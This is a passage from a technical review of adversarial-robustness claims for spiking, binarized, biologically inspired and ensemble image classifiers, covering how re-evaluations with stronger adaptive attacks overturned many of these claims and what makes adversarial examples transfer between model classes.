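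Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, gave two reasons to expect these networks to be robust. First, Poisson encoding turns each pixel into random spikes, which are more frequent for brighter pixels, so a small change to a pixel may not affect its spikes. Second, spiking neurons, especially leaky ones, dampen a perturbation at every layer, whereas a ReLU passes it on in proportion.

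One study compared an ordinary network with two spiking networks, one converted from a trained ordinary network and the other converted and then trained further. Under white-box attacks at 8/255, the further-trained network was 2 to 4.6 points more accurate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 but less accurate on CIFAR-100. The network that was only converted was no more robust than the ordinary one. Under black-box attacks, the further-trained network did best in every test.

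The black-box result is weaker evidence than it seems. The adversarial images came from a separately trained ordinary network with the same layout as the target, so they may be better at fooling ordinary networks. Sharmin and colleagues consider the comparison fair because every target received the same images, but an image is not an equally strong attack on different kinds of network.

Random encoding also hides less than it seems to, because its noise can mask a small change to one pixel without masking the sum of such changes across an image. Suppose a pixel of brightness 0.5 spikes with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps. Its spike count has a standard deviation of 1.6, while a change of 8/255 shifts the expected count by only 0.3. But if a neuron weights all 3,072 values of such a CIFAR-10 image equally, the attacker can shift the expected total by 964 spikes, while the standard deviation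 of the total is only 88.

### Substitute gradients for spikes

To train a spiking network, researchers replace the derivative of the spike with a made-up function that is largest near the threshold, usually called a surrogate gradient. Sharmin and colleagues also used one to attack these networks. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (2020) dealt with two further obstacles. If the input itself consists of spikes, the attacker has to convert a continuous gradient into spikes to add or remove. If the gradient is zero everywhere, the attack flips some input spikes at random so that it can proceed.

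An attacker can use a different substitute gradient from the one used in training. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared several under Auto-PGD, the adaptive version of PGD in AutoAttack, and found that the attack's success depended heavily on the choice. A function based on the arctangent was the strongest in most cases, and against one ImageNet network the attack using it succeeded on every image.

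The choice of surrogate gradient also matters when attacking defended spiking networks. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), two defended networks had accuracies of 45.0% and 53.6% under a single-step gradient attack that used the surrogate from training. Varying the surrogate's shape produced stronger attacks, so both figures overstate robustness.

Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, observed that layers in these networks communicate mostly through how often neurons spike, so they computed gradients from average firing rates instead of individual spikes. In the example with λ = 0.9, raising the constant input from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the rate from one spike in seven steps to one in three. The average slope is about 0.95, although the derivative is zero at almost every input. The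 attacker can follow this slope from layer to layer. Bu and colleagues concluded that leaky spiking neurons do not provide strong enough security.

More recent attacks need even less information. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the substitute's shape to the network's membrane potentials. It had a 100% success rate on ImageNet without information about which substitute was used in training. The paper's second attack, for binary inputs that change over time, succeeded on 82% of them while changing only 0.24% of the pixels.

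*MPD-SGR* (2025) tests its defence with gradients computed both through time and through firing rates, and reports that it passes a list of checks for gradient masking. Some of these checks compare one-step attacks with multi-step ones, or small perturbation budgets with large ones. A defence can pass all of those comparisons even if every attack uses a poor substitute for the gradient.

According to *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), Poisson encoding generally gives higher robust accuracy than feeding pixel values in directly, but noticeably lower clean accuracy. The paper proposes an encoder with adjustable randomness to limit this loss. Confirming that the robustness gain from random encoding is real would require an attack that averages its gradient over many random encodings of the same image.

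### Binarized networks

A binarized network stores each weight as +1 or −1, which takes one bit instead of 32. Each hidden neuron outputs only the sign of its weighted sum.

Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1, −1) and receives the input (0.50, 0.30, 0.79). The weighted sum is 0.01, so the output is +1. Changing the sum by less than 0.01 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. The same is true at every other input, except where the sum is exactly zero and the gradient is undefined. But an attacker can still flip the output to −1 by lowering the first two features by 0.005 each and raising the third by 0.005, which brings the sum to −0.005.

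The usual substitute treats the derivative of the sign as 1 when the sum is between −1 and 1, and as 0 elsewhere. In this example it gives the gradient (1, 1, −1), which is the right direction. The substitute can fail on a neuron with many inputs. If 784 pixels give a sum of 5, changing each pixel by about 0.0064, less than two grey levels, brings the sum to zero, provided no pixel is at the end of its range. But 5 lies outside the interval, so the substitute gradient is zero. Batch normalisation, which rescales the sums before the sign, makes this failure less common.

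Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, expected binarized networks to be robust because of the linearity hypothesis. If near-linearity makes networks vulnerable, a network full of jumps should be safer. They trained three kinds of network on MNIST and attacked each with a fast gradient sign step at ε = 0.3. They also made adversarial examples on a small ordinary network that had learned to imitate the target, and transferred them:

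| Network, 256 filters in the first layer | Accuracy, white-box | Accuracy, transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized, with scaling | 16% | 54% |

The scaled version multiplies the hidden values by a small learned number but is still binarized. Without scaling, the logits of a smaller version of the network were about four times as large, which saturated the computed probabilities and made the gradient vanish, as in the ResNet-20 on ballots. With scaling, the network's advantage under white-box attack disappears. Transferred examples also fooled the unscaled network far more often than the white-box attack did, which confirms that most of the 78% was due to masking. Galloway and colleagues identify this cause themselves.

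They still credit binarization with some robustness against the Carlini–Wagner attack. After 1,000 iterations, full-precision networks had zero accuracy and binarized ones had 19%. A version that chose one layer's weights at random for each prediction had 71% accuracy after 100 iterations and 38% after 1,000.

But this form of Carlini–Wagner has no fixed perturbation budget, so the remaining accuracy shows only that the search failed. In the random version, each attack step followed the gradient of a different network. Averaging gradients over many networks would probably have lowered the 38% accuracy further.

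### An exact attack on binarized networks

*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) finds adversarial examples without using gradients. Because every hidden neuron has only two possible outputs, a mixed-integer program can represent the whole network, just as it can represent a tree ensemble. The program has one binary variable for each hidden neuron and one continuous variable for the change to each pixel. The solver then finds the change within the ℓ∞ budget that most increases the target class's score relative to the predicted class's.

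The exact method works only for small networks. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a budget of 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds per digit. With 200 neurons per layer it took 777 seconds, and at larger budgets most runs reached the half-hour limit.

Khalil and colleagues therefore built a faster method, IProp, that works backwards through the network:

1. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, find the output that would favour the target class.
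2. Choose a few neurons that do not yet have this output, and try to flip them while keeping those that do.
3. Find outputs in the layer before that would produce as many of these values as possible, preferring those that need the fewest changes, and repeat until the first hidden layer.
4. Find a change to the image, within the budget, that produces as many of the chosen first-layer outputs as possible.
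5. Run the changed image through the real network, keep it if the target's relative score has risen, and start again from there.

Flipping only a few neurons at a time matters because a small change to the image cannot produce every desired output at once. Each step is a much smaller integer program, which a solver can finish in seconds.

IProp fooled the networks on more images than repeated gradient steps with the usual substitute did, for nearly all the networks and budgets tested. The gradient attack stopped improving much after about 30 seconds, while IProp continued to find better changes. Khalil and colleagues also varied a single input pixel of a small network and found that the smooth approximation behaved very differently from the actual network. Their results show that gradient attacks make binarized networks look more robust than they are. But they did not attack full-precision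 networks, so the results don't show which kind is more robust.

### Differential-equation and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A neural differential equation replaces a stack of layers with a hidden state h that changes continuously, dh/dt = f(h, t), until a final time T. The solution curves from two different starting points never cross, but they can still spread apart, so nearby inputs don't necessarily stay close together. If f changes at a rate of at most L as h varies, the distance between two curves can grow by a factor of up to e^(LT), which is about 20 when LT = 3. Robustness therefore depends on L, which training has to keep low.

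A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a curve, rather than a single weight, for each connection. Each output of a layer is a sum of these curves, Σᵢ φᵢ(xᵢ), so in a one-layer network an ℓ∞ attacker can choose the worst change to each feature separately, as with decision stumps. The curves are usually smooth, so PGD can attack these networks directly.

### Which parts of the claims survived

Adversarial training almost removes the difference between capsule and convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 43.9% for the ResNet-18 and 43.7% for the capsule network under the vote attack, and the capsule network's clean accuracy was 4 points lower. On SVHN, the capsule network was less robust, with 30.4% against 36.1%. Capsule networks kept their advantage in detection on simple images, where an attacker has to fool the classifier and the reconstruction check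 together. Reconstruction also helps without an attacker. Qin and colleagues found that the capsule network misread 92% of digits with altered contrast, but the detector flagged every error.

Adversarial examples made on ordinary networks often fail against spiking networks, and of the claims for spiking networks' robustness, this one has held up best. It protects only against attackers who cannot train a spiking network of their own and make examples on that. The advantage under white-box attack was small and inconsistent even before better surrogate gradients appeared. Poisson encoding may still help, but comparisons need to account for its lower clean accuracy.

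Binarized networks can be about as robust as full-precision ones if they are large enough. After adversarial training with PGD, Galloway and colleagues' scaled binarized network with 256 filters had 85.6% accuracy under a single gradient step at ε = 0.3, compared with 85% for the full-precision network. With 64 filters, the binarized network had 67% accuracy and the full-precision network had 80%. No exact or combinatorial attack has confirmed these numbers, and a single gradient step is a weak test of a network whose true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

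## Front ends modelled on biological vision

A perturbation that makes a network classify a school bus as an ostrich is usually invisible to a person or looks like faint noise. One possible reason is that the early stages of human vision process images differently from a network. The retina captures fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responds mainly to edges and stripes of particular orientations. Several groups have therefore put a model of these stages in front of an ordinary network, hoping to make it robust without adversarial training.

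### VOneNet

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 convolutional networks with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaques. The better a network predicted the neurons' responses, the higher its accuracy under weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. The team then built VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of a standard network with a model of V1 that training does not change.

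The model begins with Gabor filters, small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the edges. Each filter responds to stripes of its own orientation and width. The settings of the model's 512 channels are based on measurements from monkeys.

Half of the channels are simple cells, which apply a ReLU to the filter's response. The other half are complex cells, which add the squared responses of the filter and a copy whose stripes are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If the stripes in the image are shifted by a phase angle θ relative to the filter's, the two responses are proportional to cos θ and sin θ. As θ increases from 0 to a quarter of a cycle, a simple cell's output falls from 1 to 0, while a complex cell's output stays at cos²θ + sin²θ = 1.

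The last stage adds random noise, because real neurons fire a different number of spikes each time they receive the same image. The variance of the noise equals the cell's output. For an average output of 0.324 spikes, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the output. The layers after the model receive about 1.6 million of these noisy values and can average over many of them.

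The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The attack column averages over PGD attacks in three norms, and the last column covers ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. The values for the version without noise follow from the differences that Dapello and colleagues report:

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
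| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |

VOneNet almost matches adversarial training under attack and is 9 points more accurate on clean images. However, the largest ℓ∞ budget in these attacks was 1/255, a single grey level, while the adversarially trained network was trained against a budget of 4/255. The results therefore don't show how the two compare at the usual budgets. Dapello and colleagues say that adversarial training remains the strongest defence against the attacks it trains on.

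Without noise, VOneNet's filters and cells add only about 4 percentage points to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 under attack. Adding noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 also helps, but it gives less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacked and corrupted images. Combining the filters and the noise therefore improves accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

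Resemblance to V1 explains less of the robustness than the correlation suggests. VOneNet predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, but its accuracy under attack differs by 31 points between the two versions. Drawing the filter settings evenly from their biological ranges, instead of matching how common each setting is in monkeys, changed accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between training runs, and reduced accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), whose title makes a stronger claim for matching V1, also tests networks on such corruptions.

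### Attacking a random network

Noise makes the gradient unreliable as well as the output. An attacker wants to raise the average loss over the noise z,

E_z[ L(f(x, z), y) ],

but a single pass through the network gives the gradient for only one draw of z. Suppose the average gradient at some pixel is 0.1, and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the correct sign 54% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The average of 10 draws has the correct sign 62% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 84%. PGD in ℓ∞ uses only the sign, so without averaging, most of each step is wasted. Taking many small steps also helps, because the errors partly cancel along the way.

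Dapello and colleagues averaged gradients over 10 random draws at every attack step. More steps made the attack stronger, and accuracy fell to zero at large perturbation budgets, as it should. Neither check shows that 10 draws are enough to estimate the gradient well, so the reported accuracy of 51.1% may be too high.

A further experiment gives better evidence. A VOneNet trained with noise kept more than half of its gain in robustness when the noise was switched off during both the attack and the test. Randomness could not have hidden the gradient in this case, so the remaining gain probably comes from what the later layers learned while training on noisy inputs. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) avoids the problem of hidden gradients by removing the noise from its VOneNets altogether.

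### Saturated neurons

An earlier proposal, *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017), copied the neuron instead of the visual system. It started from the linearity hypothesis, under which many small changes add up in a weighted sum. A biological neuron receives input through branching fibres called dendrites, which can add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly before they behave like switches. A small change to a switch's input has almost no effect when the input is far from the threshold.

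To imitate this, they added a penalty that pushes each artificial neuron into the flat part of its activation function, where the output hardly changes. A sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, is flat at both ends. On MNIST, a saturated sigmoid network had 97.0% clean accuracy and 94.4% accuracy under a fast gradient sign step at ε = 0.25. An ordinary network dropped to 0% and an adversarially trained one to 81.7%.

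Their stronger attacks also failed. In some cases, such as trying to turn a 3 into a 7, the saturated network's label did not change after 30 million gradient steps. This is suspicious because the attack had no limit on the size of the change, so it should have succeeded.

In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) found the cause in networks they trained with the same penalty. For 97.9% of images, every element of the computed gradient was exactly zero, so the attack did not change the image. The ResNet-20 on ballots had the same kind of failure, but here it begins inside the network.

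When the input to a sigmoid is 40, its output differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The computer rounds the output to exactly 1, so it calculates the derivative, output × (1 − output), as 0. If the attacker divides the input by ten, the output is 0.982, still close to 1, but the derivative is about 0.018. Brendel and Bethge computed gradients on a network with its sigmoids flattened in this way, then tested the resulting images on the original network. Its accuracy was 96.6% under the ordinary attack and 1.7% under the modified one. A similar correction reduced the accuracy of a saturated ReLU network from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli.

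Nayebi and Ganguli also make an argument that does not depend on gradients. Their saturated networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones, as the brain's synapses do. In a linear classifier, such weights move the boundary farther from the input in ℓ∞ distance but not in ℓ2, as in the earlier example with all the weight on one pixel.

### Retina-like sampling and blur

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) modelled the eye instead. Their first method resamples the image so that pixels are dense around a fixation point and sparse farther out. The second takes four crops of increasing size around the point and shrinks them all to the size of the smallest, which imitates the range of scales in V1. Both methods average the network's logits over five fixation points. To control for the effect of averaging, they also averaged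 an ordinary network's logits over five plain crops.

At ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.02 (about five grey levels), the two methods improved accuracy by 0 to 30 points over the better of the ordinary networks. At larger budgets they made little difference. On CIFAR-10, every network without adversarial training had close to 0% accuracy at 0.05, and the adversarially trained network was more robust than both methods. On ImageNet, resampling did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 62.9% against 61.3% for plain crops.

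*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) introduced R-Blur, which keeps the pixels in place but adds noise to the image, then blurs it and removes colour more strongly with distance from the fixation point. At test time, a model of human gaze selects five fixation points. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD, R-Blur was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the VOneNet front end and up to 33 points more accurate than a resampling method. Adversarially trained models were still more robust to attacks, but R-Blur did better on strong ordinary corruptions.

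A wide blur averages a checkerboard of +ε and −ε changes in neighbouring pixels to almost zero, but a whole region brightened by ε is still brighter by ε after blurring. An attacker who includes the blur in the gradient computation will therefore use broad patterns, which still work within the same ℓ∞ budget. Shah and Raj also certified R-Blur with randomized smoothing and got accuracies close to those of smoothing without the blur.

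### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the strongest claim for a design of this kind in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They point out that the eye never sees a single still frame, because it constantly makes tiny movements and sees objects at varying sharpness. Their network therefore receives four versions of each image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, each with random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast.

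They also noticed that an attack on a network's final answer barely affects its middle layers. If the network classifies an attacked image of a dog as a car, a linear classifier trained on a middle layer usually still classifies it as a dog. So they trained a linear classifier on every layer and combined the outputs using a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across layers from all of that class's values. A class's score is the median of the resulting values or, for layers of one network, the third-highest.

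Suppose two layers each give "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 1, and an attacked third layer gives "cat" 0 and "dog" 10. With a plain average, "dog" wins by 4 to 1.3. CrossMax with the median changes the values to 0, 0 and −10 for "cat", with a median of 0, and to −1, −1 and 0 for "dog", with a median of −1. "Cat" wins because one extreme layer cannot determine the median.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such ensembles and reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised the accuracies to 78% and 51%, above the best published results at the time. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images.

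But CrossMax also makes the gradient less useful. Each class score depends on a few selected values, so the gradient contains no information about most layers, and the selection changes as the attack proceeds. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the original attack on a network they had modified so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found only 60% of these examples.

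They then trained single ensembles with the published code, because the models behind the highest claims were not public, and strengthened the attack step by step. Each accuracy, in percent, is an average of ten runs on 100 images:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, then transfer | 32.6 | 22.2 |
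| The same with averaged gradients | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of two adaptive attacks on each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single improvement to the attack came from taking more steps on CIFAR-100, and from removing CrossMax while computing the gradient on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, averaging gradients over more draws helped up to about 100 draws per step, ten times as many as in the VOneNet evaluation.

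The first version of this re-evaluation ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and mistakenly measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the changes could reach 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger ensemble that uses all 54 layers of its network. It was above 20%, which is more than 13.6% but less than half of the original 48%.

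*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can break published defences by themselves, lists one result for this defence. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered the defence's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%. Zhang and colleagues had already found far stronger attacks, so this result shows the agent's limits at the time and is not evidence that the defence is robust.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it produce changes that people can interpret. Attacks on their ensemble often do, for example by adding dog-like features to a cat. The ensemble's low accuracy under adaptive attack shows that interpretable changes do not guarantee robustness.

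### Monkey neurons

All these designs assume that the primate visual system is robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this assumption on neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Because they could not compute gradients through the brain, they fitted an adversarially trained network to the neurons' responses and attacked the network. They showed the resulting images to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each, retrained the network on the new recordings and repeated the cycle over six days.

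The perturbations had ℓ2 lengths from 1 to 10. Changing a single pixel from black to white is a perturbation of length 1.73, so the smallest perturbation is shorter than that, even though it is spread over the whole image. When 50 people saw pairs of images for 100 milliseconds each, they detected a perturbation of length 1 with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Guo and colleagues measured how much adversarial perturbations changed each recording site's response, relative to its usual variation between images. The 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites may be more sensitive than measured, because the attack used an imperfect model of them. On average, a perturbation of length 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least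 preferred category as to one from its most preferred category. At length 10, responses averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories.

Each perturbation targeted a single site, but recognition draws on many, so this does not show that the monkey would have mistaken one object for another. If a decision averaged the responses of 100 sites equally and only the targeted site's response changed, the average would change by one hundredth as much. Guo and colleagues leave open whether later processing corrects such errors or whether primate vision is less robust than it seems.

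### Human judgements

Behavioural experiments have mostly used larger changes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that images made to fool many networks also influenced people who saw them only briefly. Guo and colleagues report that the ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, four times the usual one, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 48.7. They give lengths between 21.4 and 43 for *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), and describe all of these changes as clearly visible. Above a length of about 20, an attacker can fool people without a model by pasting in part of another object.

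In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported that perturbations made to fool networks also bias human choices, though such a bias need not be large enough to make people misclassify most images. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found a stronger effect. Small ℓ2 perturbations generated with adversarially trained networks reliably changed the category that people saw, while those from ordinary networks did not. The paper does not claim that every image has such a perturbation nearby.

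Every experiment on people uses images made by attacking a model, so people may be easier to fool than the results suggest. But if people with unlimited time agree that a picture of a house now shows a road, the picture is arguably no longer an adversarial example. Fort reports a case like this at 8/255, where a lecture audience chose the attacker's label for two small images. The audience had only a few classes to choose from, so the effect still needs to be tested in a controlled experiment. Guo and colleagues suggest attacking human judgements repeatedly and updating the model after each round, as they did for neurons. Running that experiment with both brief and unlimited viewing would distinguish hasty mistakes from changes in what the image shows.

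## Transfer of adversarial examples between model classes

An attacker without access to a classifier's gradients can make adversarial examples using a surrogate model and try them on the classifier. How often these examples transfer is also evidence about what causes adversarial vulnerability. They should transfer often between model classes if the cause is in the data, and rarely if it is in how one class computes its decisions.

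### Five classes on the same digits

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained a convolutional network, a logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST. They made adversarial examples on each model and tested them on all five and on a majority vote of the five. Depending on which model the examples were made on, the decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of them, and the network between 0.82% and 38.27%. These ranges may include a model's errors on its own examples, because the results cover every pair of models. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on the logistic regression, the tree 87.42% and the majority vote 44.14%.

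The source models are not fully comparable. Papernot and colleagues attacked the network, the logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier with a gradient sign step of ε = 0.25, or 64 grey levels, which is eight times the usual limit for photographs. They tuned the SVM attack to the same average ℓ1 change, 11.5%, but could not do this for the tree attack, which changed the digits by only 1.05%. If examples made against the tree rarely fool the network, the small change may be the whole reason.

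The tree's own results are also hard to interpret. Ordinary trees often place thresholds very close to black or white, so a large change to every pixel crosses many of them, whatever its direction. Testing the tree on random changes of the same size would show how many of its errors depend on the attack.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They had each service label 800 inputs, then trained a logistic regression surrogate on each set of labels. Adversarial examples made using the surrogates fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. But the surrogates were trained to imitate their targets, so these high rates do not show that separately trained models share weaknesses.

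### Three quantities that predict transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the target's loss as linear near the input. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ that of the surrogate's. An ℓ2 attack of size ε on the surrogate moves the input along ĝ, which raises the target's loss by about

ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(ĝ, g).

A white-box attack would raise the target's loss by ε‖g‖₂. The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients, called gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖₂, matters whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

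The third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss, or how much the loss at an input changes when the surrogate is trained on a different sample of the same data. If it changes a lot, the attack is likely to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate's training sample that the target does not share.

For a linear model, the loss gradient is parallel to the weights, so alignment depends only on the angle between the two weight vectors. Classifier A from the start of this report has weights (3, 4), and classifier B uses only the first feature, with weights (1, 0). Their alignment is 3/5 = 0.6. On the input (0.9, 0.8), the minimal ℓ2 perturbation is 0.18 for A and 0.16 for B. An attack on A has to be 0.16/0.6 ≈ 0.27 long to change B's prediction as well, and an attack on B has to be 0.18/0.6 = 0.30 long to change A's. With a budget of 0.2, both classifiers are vulnerable but no example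 transfers, while a budget of 0.31 allows transfer in both directions.

Transfer can also be one-sided. The best ℓ∞ attack on A lowers both features equally, and it is as effective against B as B's own attack. But an ℓ∞ attack on B that changes only the first feature is only 3/7 as effective against A as A's own attack.

Demontis and colleagues measured alignment between classifiers of handwritten 8s and 9s, training the surrogate and the target on different images. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs had an alignment of only 0.14. A strongly regularised linear SVM had an alignment of 0.83 with a strongly regularised RBF SVM and 0.67 with a network trained without weight decay. Two networks trained without weight decay had an alignment of 0.65 with each other. In these tests, regularisation mattered more than whether the two models belonged to the same model class.

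Alignment also predicted how well attacks transferred. Across pairs of models, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the error under a transferred attack to the error under a white-box attack. On Android malware, the correlation was 0.69. Strongly regularised surrogates usually worked better. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, examples made on the strongly regularised linear SVM gave the targets an average error of 64% to 69%, depending on the amount of surrogate training data, compared with 22% to 41% for examples made on the weakly regularised SVM.

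The raw transfer rate can be misleading because it also depends on how robust the target is. With a budget of 1, adversarial examples from the strongly regularised linear SVM caused an error of 22% to 28% on the weakly regularised linear SVM and 7% on the strongly regularised RBF SVM. White-box attacks caused errors of 96% and 10% on the same two models. The RBF SVM made fewer errors on the transferred examples, but those errors were a much larger share of its white-box error.

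Random forests were an exception. At the same budget, every surrogate gave them an error between 42% and 54%, while no surrogate raised the error of any other target above 28%. One tree labeled a digit "8" whenever a particular pixel had a value above 0.002, and an attack that raised this pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the label. With two equally common classes, we would expect an error near 50% if almost every altered digit got the same label. Such errors require very little alignment, and the same weakness may explain much of the tree's high error in the MNIST matrix. Forests were much more robust on malware, where the ℓ1 attack changed only a few features.

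### A direction that works on every linear classifier

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that some transfer is unavoidable between linear classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the training data without error, and let w* be the weight vector, scaled to length 1, of the one with the largest margin. A standard result about SVMs gives

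w* = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0,

where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. Now take any other linear classifier with weights w and bias b that labels the training data correctly. Because Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ is zero, adding b to every term changes nothing, so

w·w* = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σᵢ αᵢ > 0,

where γ is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) on the training data. Every accurate linear classifier therefore has a positive alignment with w*. Moving a positive input against w*, or a negative one along it, eventually changes the label, however training chose w. A second theorem covers two classifiers trained on separate samples and applies to most of their training inputs if the samples are large.

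The step needed may be long. For the training input closest to the boundary, a step just over the largest margin is enough, but an input with 20 times the score may need a step up to 20 times as long. Charles and colleagues leave limits on the size of the perturbation to future work.

Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries show why the size of a perturbation matters for transfer. In their two-feature example, a step of 1 from a class centre along the first feature reaches both the untilted boundary and one tilted by 89°. The shortest attack on the tilted classifier is only 0.017 long, but it would have to be extended to about 57 in the same direction to reach the untilted boundary too. The theorem guarantees a shared direction, but the smallest adversarial examples for the tilted classifier do not fool the untilted one.

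Charles and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are all non-negative. The inputs that such a network labels negative form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Take one negative and one positive training input, and let v be the positive one minus the negative one. If an attacker could move some negative input along v forever without leaving the region, convexity would put the positive training input inside it too. So moving far enough along v changes the label of every negative input, for every such network that fits the data. But v is the difference between two real images, so the change may be large enough to show a different object.

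The same v also works on linear classifiers, but w* does not always work on these networks. Charles and colleagues found a matching asymmetry on MNIST, where they trained 50 networks and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random digits. Examples made on networks fooled SVMs much more often than random noise of the same size did, but examples made on SVMs fooled networks only slightly more often than noise. This seems to contradict the good results that Demontis and colleagues got with linear surrogates, but they used a two-class task and strong regularisation. A more weakly regularised SVM may be a poor surrogate because of its weights, even if linear models in general are not.

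### Nearby boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different model classes. They trained a logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network on MNIST, moved each test digit in a straight line and recorded where each model changed its label. In most cases, the boundaries of two models were closer to each other than to the digit. For example, when they moved a digit towards the nearest digit of another class, the logistic regression changed its label after a distance of about 4, and the other models changed theirs within 1 of that distance. An attack that goes slightly past one model's boundary is therefore likely to cross another's. For attacks made on the SVM, however, the gaps between boundaries were much larger.

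Adversarial training moved the decision boundary less than one might expect. In the direction of attacks on an ordinarily trained network, that network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original input. The average gap between this boundary and a second network's was 0.32 when the second network had ordinary training and 0.63 when it had adversarial training. The attacks had a length of 5, so most were still more than long enough to cross both boundaries.

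Tramèr and colleagues also counted the independent directions in which an attack succeeds. If an attack needs only a fifth of the effect of a perturbation along the gradient, up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions can each have that effect, because the squares of these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. For a pair of fully connected networks on MNIST, they found an average of 44 such directions on the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the surrogate had 15, of which about 2 transferred. The number of shared directions can therefore vary greatly even within one model class.

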